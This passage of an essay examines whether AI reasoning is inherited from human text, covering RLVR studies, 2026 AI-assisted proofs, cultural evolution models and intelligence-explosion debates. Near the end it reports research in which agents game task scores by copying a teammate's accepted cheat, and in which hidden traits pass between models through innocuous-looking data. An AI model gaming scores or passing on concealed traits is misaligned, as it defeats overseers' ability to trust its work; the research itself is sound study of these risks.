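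Zhang and colleagues think this reconciles the two sides. Studies that found no new ability mostly used school mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers heavily, while studies that found new ability used tasks that pretraining barely covers. The explanation is persuasive, but nobody can check it directly on commercial models without knowing what is in their training text.

Their second experiment tested whether a skill would carry over to a new kind of story. The pretraining data included problems of every length in one setting, but at most a few of the simplest problems in another. The models then practised both settings equally. Practice did not carry the skill over when the second setting had made up none or only 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data. When it had made up 1 per cent, the skill carried over to problems with up to twenty operations.

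The children who sold goods in Indian markets had a similar difficulty, since they could calculate prices but could not do the same sums on paper. The experiment suggests that a little early experience of the second setting might be enough to connect it to the first. However, one per cent here is about 100 million tokens, which is not a small amount.

Song and colleagues kept training a model on written examples while it practised through reinforcement learning. They pretrained the model, which had 124 million parameters, on 20 billion tokens, and also gave it worked solutions to reasoning puzzles that a program had written. Worked solutions usually come after pretraining and stop when practice begins. When the researchers mixed them into the last part of pretraining and all of the practice, the model solved more puzzles on the first attempt, and more at least once in sixteen attempts, for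 the same amount of computing. The narrowing that Yue and colleagues saw may therefore come partly from removing the examples, and not from reinforcement learning itself.

### Habits that have to come first

Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues found in 2025 that two language models of the same size improved by very different amounts after the same reinforcement learning. They were trained on Countdown, a game in which players combine a few numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The accuracy of Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rose to about 60 per cent, while Meta's Llama levelled off at about 30. Before this training, Qwen already had some useful habits that Llama seldom showed. It sometimes checked a result, went back after a dead end, set itself a smaller goal or worked backwards from the target.

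The researchers then briefly trained Llama on examples of these habits, and with the same practice it caught up with Qwen. Examples with wrong answers worked about as well as correct ones if they showed the habits. Llama also caught up after further pretraining on mathematical web text that the researchers selected and rewrote to emphasize the habits.

This is some of the best evidence for the inheritance view in the literature on reinforcement learning. People check results and abandon bad lines of reasoning in their writing when they expect a reader to object, as the Skeptic does in Dutilh Novaes's account of deduction. A model that has picked up these habits from text can correct itself, and RLVR then rewards it for doing so. But the study used small models and one game, and other tasks may need other habits.

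Some of the gains need very little training. Yin and colleagues raised one model's score on a mathematics test from 71.6 to 79.8 per cent with an ordinary RLVR run on competition problems. Training the same model on everyday chat prompts, with a second model rating its replies and no answer key, raised the score to 79.2. About a thousand prompts produced most of that improvement. A thousand chat prompts cannot teach much mathematics, so the training must mainly have brought out what the model had already learned, much as setting problems on a distant planet did for unschooled adults.

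RLVR can also lead a model away from reasoning as people write it. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 40 kinds of puzzle. They measured how much each answer depended on the steps written before it by cutting the steps off early and checking whether the model already gave the same answer. Accuracy rose with training, but on 19 of the 40 puzzles the answers came to depend less on the written steps. On puzzles that involve rearranging a grid of numbers, the steps shrank to vague plans while the answers improved. Where the answers hardly depended on the steps by the end of training, models trained to answer immediately did about as well.

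So the models had learned a way to reach the answer inside the network without following the written steps. The reward favoured this method only because it produced correct answers. Brief training on good worked solutions before RLVR kept the written steps important, which suggests that models need examples to keep reasoning in writing when a shortcut would also give the right answer.

### Systems that learned without human examples

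Reinforcement learning can produce great skill without human examples if the task itself provides a way to check the result. David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind showed this with AlphaZero, described in *Science* in 2018. They gave it the rules of chess but no human games. For each position, a neural network suggested promising moves and estimated the chance of winning. A search program used this output to examine positions several moves ahead, and usually found better moves than the network had suggested. The network then learned to predict the moves chosen by the search and the result of the game.

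After four hours of training on many processors, AlphaZero played better than Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time. In a match of 1,000 games, it won 155 and lost 6. It discovered several standard human openings on its own, as well as ways of playing that surprised grandmasters.

AlphaZero avoids the problem of the eight wrong solutions. When a program plays itself, one side usually wins even if both play badly, so it can learn from the start. A beginner who attempts a research problem in mathematics may never succeed. Chess also has fixed rules and a small set of legal moves, while someone writing a proof can introduce any definition they like. AlphaZero therefore shows that a machine can discover excellent methods nobody taught it, but not that a machine could have invented proof.

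*Absolute Zero*, which Andrew Zhao and colleagues published in May 2025, applied self-play to language models. One model both sets and solves short programming puzzles. In each puzzle, it must predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. Running the code shows whether the solution is right. For setting a puzzle, the model earns a reward equal to one minus the share of attempts that solve it, or zero if every attempt fails. A puzzle solved in one of four attempts therefore earns 0.75. This keeps practice near the limit of what the model can do, where Zhang and colleagues found it most useful.

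The model trained without any practice problems written by people, yet on average it did slightly better at mathematics and programming than similar models trained on tens of thousands of them. Stronger starting models gained more. The "zero" in the title refers only to the practice problems. The researchers began with a model already trained on a vast amount of human text and code, and its puzzles were in Python, a language that people designed. No one has yet reported a system that began with neither human text nor formal logic and learned to reason across many subjects. Models trained briefly on artificial data before text come closest, but they still needed the text.

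### The Riemann hypothesis

The mathematical results of 2026 are a harder test of how far a model can go beyond what it has read. The most famous result concerns prime numbers. A simple formula estimates how many primes there are below a given number, and the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, implies that the estimate is always close. For example, there are about 38 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis limits the error to about a million.

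In August, staff at Anthropic asked a research version of the company's model Claude to prove the hypothesis. Claude failed, but produced a new result on a related problem, which Anthropic presented as extending the reach of mathematicians' earlier ideas. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* stated that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week before.

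Three months later it had a proof. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who had worked on it with Claude, released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Volunteers confirmed that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code runs without errors, and that it proves exactly that statement. Several independent programs then checked the logic, including two that have themselves been proved never to accept an invalid proof.

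Much of the method comes from earlier work. In 1969 the Soviet mathematician Sergei Stepanov found a new way to prove an analogous theorem about equations over finite number systems. To show that an equation has few solutions, he built a polynomial that is zero many times over at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 can be zero at most 1,000 times, counting repeats, so if it is zero ten times at each solution, there are at most 100 solutions. Stepanov's technique depends on counting these repeated zeros, and there is no obvious way to do that with ordinary whole numbers.

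The new proof gets the same effect from theta lifts, an established way of turning a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, a guide to the code, describes chains of about √x lifts, where x is the size of the numbers under study. For numbers around a trillion, a chain has about a million lifts. Alpöge had brought together the ideas that suggested such a chain, and Claude then proposed its length and did much of the technical work that followed. Theta lifts and Stepanov's argument were both already in the literature, and the new step was to use such a long chain of lifts to get the effect of Stepanov's argument.

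Alpöge's part in the work makes the proof weaker evidence of what models can do alone. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta Magazine report that describes months of repeated work under expert guidance and quotes the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who thinks the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years. A model that had read none of that work could hardly have found this proof. But few people, if any, know all of it, so wide reading may have given the model an advantage that no single mathematician had.

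Nobody yet understands the whole argument. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge chose not to publish them. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians attended a talk about the proof in Cambridge on 1 December. Greek geometers wrote so that a reader could check each step at a glance. A program checked this proof, using rules that people developed in writing, and that check is why anyone can trust so long an argument. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof by a human author. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it.

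### Fields, Fourier transforms and curves

On 26 October OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of a famous open problem. The other half, about the smallest possible mass in the theory, was still open in late November.

OpenAI gave the proof to five physicists and mathematicians, who held it back from publication while they reviewed it. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI's first theorem was a bit too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. They add that the earlier work on which the construction rests "is not properly credited". They do not name that work, but people had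 been trying to build the theory for decades. In the 1980s, for example, Tadeusz Bałaban wrote a long series of papers on a version in which space and time form a grid.

So part of the construction is inherited, and the missing credit makes it hard to tell how much. The completed proof is still new, because no one had managed one before. As the committee's first complaint shows, somebody also has to judge whether the theorem is the one physicists wanted, because a proof checker like Lean can only confirm that it follows from its definitions.

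Fast multiplication is a clearer case of a model going against what people had written. The school method for multiplying two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps. Around 1960 Andrey Kolmogorov suggested that no method could be much faster, but a student, Anatoly Karatsuba, found a faster one within a week. In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen came close to n log n steps by using the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves. They guessed that n log n was the limit. David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven reached it in 2019, and most experts thought the question was settled.

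On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published model-generated algorithms that multiply whole numbers and compute Fourier transforms in very slightly fewer than n log n steps, as Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse*. On 24 November it went further, showing that the least possible number of steps for a Fourier transform, in the standard model of such calculations, is about n times the square root of log n. For a million numbers, that is about 4.5 million steps instead of 20 million. These figures ignore constant factors, which could cancel the saving in practice.

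The model inherited the way of counting steps and the long use of Fourier transforms for multiplication, but not the faster algorithms. Almost everything it could have read on the subject gave reason not to expect them, and a model that only repeated the most common opinion in its training text would have called n log n the limit. OpenAI's October release contained 377 results, most of which came from a single prompt, according to the report that Torres summarises. That leaves an expert much less opportunity to have supplied the ideas than with the Riemann hypothesis.

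The searches for elliptic curves relied the most on earlier methods. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ − 2, and its rank is the number of independent solutions in fractions needed to build all the others, apart from a finite set of exceptions. No one knows whether ranks have an upper limit. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches found new curves that raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* traces the main technique to Noam Elkies, who pioneered it in 2006.

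Famous problems are a poor sample of what models can do, because companies announce successes and seldom failures. The physicist Suvrat Raju and a colleague collected a fairer set, which Kagan-Kans (2026) describes in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*. They asked physicists for minor unpublished findings, each about a day's work for a leading researcher. In preliminary results from September, leading models solved about 60 per cent of the problems. By the time the set was complete, GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90 per cent. The answers had never been online, so the model could not have memorized them, though its training text surely covered the methods.

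### Predicted limits that have failed

In mathematics, models have disproved the claims that training on culture leaves them able only to imitate and that they cannot find results nobody had written down. The faster Fourier transform, for example, was absent from the literature and contrary to most predictions in it. Farrell and Shalizi expected models to handle rare and new cases badly. That may still be true of many everyday tasks, but models have solved problems that no human expert had been able to solve.

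Models can also carry out long chains of reasoning without the feared accumulation of errors, at least where a program can check each step. The 17-million-line Riemann proof exists because a model could find its errors and try again.

These results do not settle the dispute about RLVR, because outsiders cannot tell how much of the models' ability came from pretraining, from practice, or from very long attempts with access to a checker. Even if a base model could in principle have written the same proof once in an astronomical number of attempts, that would be of no practical interest.

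The results also have not refuted the view that the models' reasoning began with what they inherited from human text. Every system that proved these theorems had learned from human text, and the Riemann and Yang–Mills proofs both rest on earlier human work. AlphaZero learned without either, but people had given it the rules of its games.

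## To December 2026: how fast inherited reasoning can grow

The proofs of 2026 extended what people had already written, and later models can learn from them. Human skills have accumulated similarly, but not always steadily. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, rising seas cut Tasmania off from the rest of Australia. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool, while people 200 kilometres to the north had nearly all of those and hundreds more. The Tasmanians' ancestors had made bone tools, but these disappear from the archaeological record about 3,500 years ago.

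Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, attributes such losses to a fall in the number of people who could learn from one another. In his model, everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person. Most end up worse than that person, but a few do better through luck or experiment, and the best of them becomes the next person to copy. Each generation, average skill changes by:

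−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

α is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, β is how much the copies vary, and N is the number of learners. The natural logarithm, ln N, rises by 0.69 every time N doubles. It appears in the formula because the best copy in a large group is likely to be better than the best copy in a small one. The 0.577 comes from the curve Henrich used to describe how copies vary.

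If α is 7 and β is 1, skill grows only when ln N is above 6.42, which means more than about 616 learners. For a harder skill with an α of 8, the threshold is about 1,670. The formula gives these changes per generation:

| Learners | Easier skill (α = 7) | Harder skill (α = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.8 | −2.8 |
| 800 | +0.3 | −0.7 |
| 4,000 | +1.9 | +0.9 |

Henrich estimates that Tasmania had about 800 learners for any one skill, after leaving out children, older people and whichever sex did not practise it. A group of that size could keep improving an easier skill while losing a harder one. He points out that Tasmanian stone tools became slightly finer as bone tools disappeared. But nobody had measured α or β for a real skill, so the numbers only illustrate how the model works.

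In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues object that the result depends on people copying the best person. In their simulations, population size made no difference when people copied the most common behaviour or learned only from a parent. Fieldwork suggests that children in small societies learn mostly from their parents. Henrich had found that learning from parents slows the change without moving the threshold, but only if people also sometimes copy the best person.

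Vaesen and colleagues also doubt the Tasmanian story. Bone points are the only artefact that Tasmanians are known to have given up, and making one took little more than breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians kept making woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes, which are harder to make. Of eight studies that compared population size with at least one other possible cause of complex culture, only two found that population mattered. Tasmania is therefore weak support for the model. The model's arithmetic still holds wherever learners can find and copy the best example, which may be easier for machines than it was for Tasmanians.

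### A million copies of one model

A company can run a million copies of a language model, but the copies share the same network, so they tend to make the same mistakes and miss the same ideas. They therefore don't count as a million learners in Henrich's model, where a mistake that everyone makes adds to α and only differences between learners add to β. If β fell from 1 to 0.5 while α stayed at 7, the threshold would rise from 616 learners to about 675,000.

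A developer, however, can copy a trained network exactly, whereas a skilled person's knowledge is hard to pass on. Exact copying makes α and β both zero, so skill neither falls nor grows. Growth needs some variation and a way to keep the best results. If the variation is small, with a β of 0.1, but the typical loss α is only 0.2, five learners are enough for skill to grow. Low losses can make up for small variation, so the number of copies matters less than how faithfully they pass on improvements and how much their attempts differ.

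Henrich assumes that learners can tell who is most skilled. A proof checker does this for mathematics, but many subjects have no equivalent. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed what can happen without selection. They trained a series of models, each on text written by the one before. Each model learned from typical copies instead of the best ones. Rare material disappeared first, and after several rounds the output was repetitive nonsense. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues later avoided the collapse in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) by keeping the original human text and adding the models' text to it.

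### Chollet's argument against an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which an AI slightly better than people at designing AI builds a better one, which builds an even better one, until machines far surpass people. In 2017 François Chollet, an AI researcher at Google, cited the role of culture to argue that this cannot happen.

Chollet wrote that a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have had a small vocabulary, no writing and few problems to practise on. People today can do far more with the same brain because they have books, mathematics and computers. He concluded that most human intelligence lies in civilisation, outside any one brain, and that no single person or AI could build an AI better than itself. Civilisation has long been improving its own tools, and he thought this had produced steady progress, with about as much new physics between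 1950 and 2000 as in the half-century before.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued for years that an explosion was possible, answered Chollet in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. His best example was AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero. Go masters learn from earlier masters, in a tradition built up over many generations. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and overtook them all in three days. Yudkowsky also pointed out that the world economy reinvests its output and has grown exponentially. Boaz Barak, in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017), also replied that science has been speeding up, because its tools help people build better tools.

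Yudkowsky thought that adding more people was an inefficient way to think. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of thousands who planned their moves together online. Similarly, in Henrich's formula, doubling the number of learners adds only 0.69β to each generation's progress. Human science is also held back because every newborn has to learn everything again.

Chollet's premise that human intelligence lies largely in culture fits much of the evidence about number words and schooling, but his conclusion doesn't follow from it. If so much of intelligence is cultural, a machine that has read most of what people have written begins with a large share of it. The premise would limit an AI that developed without access to human culture. AlphaGo Zero is also a weaker example than Yudkowsky suggests, because the rules of Go always determine who has won, while scientists have no such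 rule for deciding which of two theories will prove more useful.

Chollet's more durable point is that when one part of a system improves, other parts become bottlenecks. Yudkowsky partly accepted this. He guessed that researchers who thought a thousand times faster might make AI progress only fifty times faster, because they would still have to wait for computers to run some of their experiments.

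### Whether AI has already had its cultural leap

People went from stone tools to spacecraft in a short time by evolutionary standards, although their brains changed little. Some researchers expect AI to make a similar leap, which they call a sharp left turn, with abilities that suddenly outrun the methods for keeping it safe. Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that the human leap had a cause that AI developers have already used up.

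He argues that a brain that adjusts itself twice a second does so about 1.2 billion times in twenty years, while evolution adjusts the genes once a generation. In most species, death wipes out nearly everything the brain learned. In his account, once people could pass on even one ten-thousandth of it, culture could advance about 100,000 times as fast as genes. That speedup came from keeping knowledge that would otherwise have been lost. Training a language model involves no comparable loss, since each new model starts with the knowledge that people have recorded.

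The argument depends on an uncertain account of human history. Many animals learn from their parents, so the ability to pass on knowledge was not new, and something else may have made culture start growing quickly, such as fire, more flexible language or better cooperation. If the cause was a particular invention rather than the start of transmission, AI might still discover one of its own.

A reader made a related objection in the comments on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The scientific revolution came long after people began to learn from one another, and it required at least some of them to understand why their methods worked. An AI that reached a similar understanding might suddenly learn much more from text it had already read, and so have a cultural leap of its own.

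Another commenter noted that if you lock some mathematicians in a building for a month with pens and paper, they come out knowing more mathematics, though nobody gave them new information. The language models of 2023 could not learn like this. Someone replied that they would need to be better at recognising good answers than at producing them. The reply anticipated RLVR, which has worked best in mathematics and programming because a program can recognise good answers in those fields.

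Pope described two ways in which AI could still improve very fast. Models might contribute to AI research, and progress might speed up sharply around the time they contributed more than people did. Or they might seek out their own new training data, for example by running biology experiments. He expected either change to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture, and easier to study in advance.

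### A learner that needs no inherited text

In 2025, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued against relying on text. He regards most of the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, as one fairly uniform learning algorithm that starts out knowing almost nothing. People with the same brain design as those who lived on the African savannah later invented farming, science and rockets, and no other species taught them how. He concludes that a learning algorithm can reason without existing text to learn from, and he expects somebody to discover how to program one.

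He thinks such a program could learn from scratch with a thousandth of the computing power that developers used to train language models in 2022, perhaps on a single gaming graphics card. He also expects that language models will never be able to found and run a large company without help, because imitating people can't take them beyond what people already know.

Byrnes mentions deaf children in Nicaragua who created a new sign language, with a grammar nobody had given them, after schools brought them together in the late 1970s. But they invented it as a group, and the four deaf Nicaraguan adults whom Spaepen and her colleagues studied had not invented reliable signs for numbers above three on their own. Modern humans also existed for almost 300,000 years before they began to farm. So human brains can build a culture without inheriting one, but it took a great many of them a very long time.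 Byrnes would reply that machines could think faster and share what they learned more easily.

Tenenbaum (2026) also sees a route to intelligent machines that starts from how minds work before language. He notes that young children and animals learn quickly and robustly without language, while language models succeed at some tasks and fail unpredictably at others. This is good evidence that quick learning doesn't require text, but weaker evidence about abstract reasoning, because the toddlers who worked out that matching blocks play music were not following a long argument.

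The 2026 results in mathematics support Byrnes's critics, because they went past the ceiling he expected, at least where a program can check the answer. Nobody has built the algorithm he describes so far, but that is poor evidence that it can't be found, so that question is still open.

### When human text runs out

If models depend on human text, their progress might slow once they have read all of it. The best-known estimate, from Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI in *Will we run out of data?* (2024), puts the stock of useful public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a likely range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If training datasets kept growing at the same pace, developers would run out of new text between 2026 and 2032.

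Training collections may not have kept growing like that. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, less than most outsiders had estimated. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token and twenty tokens per parameter, so 10²⁶ operations would use about 18 trillion tokens, or 6 per cent of the estimated stock. Even at a hundred tokens per parameter, it would use only about 41 trillion.

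These calculations treat all text alike, but the inheritance view suggests that proofs, worked examples and explanations matter most for reasoning, and they are a small part of the internet. Developers could run short of them much sooner. One remedy is to train on the same text more than once. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) that training on the same text up to four times was almost as useful as training on new text. Developers also have models rewrite existing documents or produce worked solutions, and RLVR lets a model learn from its own successful attempts.

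These substitutes depend on human text to different degrees. A rewritten textbook contains the same methods as the original, while a proof that a model found by trial and error may use a new one. When developers train the next model on that proof, they pass on reasoning that no person wrote.

Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress, meaning better ways of training rather than more computing power. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated that such progress was cutting the computing power needed for a given result about sixfold each year. Researchers often count better selection of training data as algorithmic progress, so this growth doesn't necessarily favour Byrnes, who thinks the learning algorithm matters more than the text. If much of the gain came from finding better explanations for models to read, it would support the inheritance view instead.

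### Is AI speeding up AI research?

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, examined internal data from Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders cannot check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

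By contrast, Google DeepMind had reported a month earlier that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of its code changes, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). The company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and investment.

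Both reports may be right, since they cover different companies and a measure based on well-specified tasks could rise faster than a broader index. But in an interview that The News International reported on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains. Either the situation had changed within weeks, or he was counting help that does not visibly change the index's trend.

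METR's finding counts against Chollet's expectation of steady progress, but it falls short of an explosion. If a score that used to rise by ten points a year now rises by twenty, progress is faster but not out of control. In an explosion, the rate would keep increasing, and we can't tell from one doubling whether it will. The result is closer to Pope's first route. Google's experience suggests that having AI write most of the code isn't enough to cause the sharp bend Pope described, perhaps because people still decide what to build.

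Faster progress fits the inheritance view and Byrnes's view of learning equally well. Models that have read the research literature should be able to help with research, and so should any capable learner, whatever it had learned from. Other findings distinguish the two views better. In Gandhi's experiments, Llama gained as much from practice as Qwen only after it had seen examples of checking and backtracking, which suggests that practice works better when a model has already inherited those habits. The gains from training on random cellular automata count against the inheritance view, since no human reasoning went into those patterns.

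Progress in subjects where no program can check the answer would be a better test. If models depend on human text in those subjects, their progress should slow as the best text runs out, even while they keep improving quickly in mathematics and programming. A learner that could gain knowledge from experience in any subject should improve in both kinds. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, so it cannot show which is happening.

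### Practices that spread among agents

Many AI systems now work as agents, which carry out long tasks and often read one another's work. They can therefore pick up practices, some of them bad, from each other as well as from human text. Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026) describes 17 preregistered experiments on whether agents would cheat to get a high score without doing the task properly. The experiments used six leading models and about 20,000 agents.

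Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Their model could already cheat, so the example mainly affected when it did, much as the distant planet affected when unschooled adults reasoned from premises. The agents also went on to cheat on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

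This is a simple form of cultural transmission that works through what the agents read during a task. Their networks do not change, so the habit lasts only as long as the agents can see a record of it. It could last longer if developers used such records to train the next model.

Training can also pass on traits that people cannot see in the text. For *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues prompted a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained another copy of the original model on the lists alone. It named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. The effect generally disappeared when the two models started from different networks. Models that start from the same network may therefore come to share more traits as they are trained on each other's output, which would reduce the variety that Henrich's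 formula requires for growth.

Henrich's learners improve because they copy whoever is best at the skill, but Vaid's agents copied a teammate that had found a way to cheat on the task. Rejecting the cheat in front of the agents did little to stop it from spreading.
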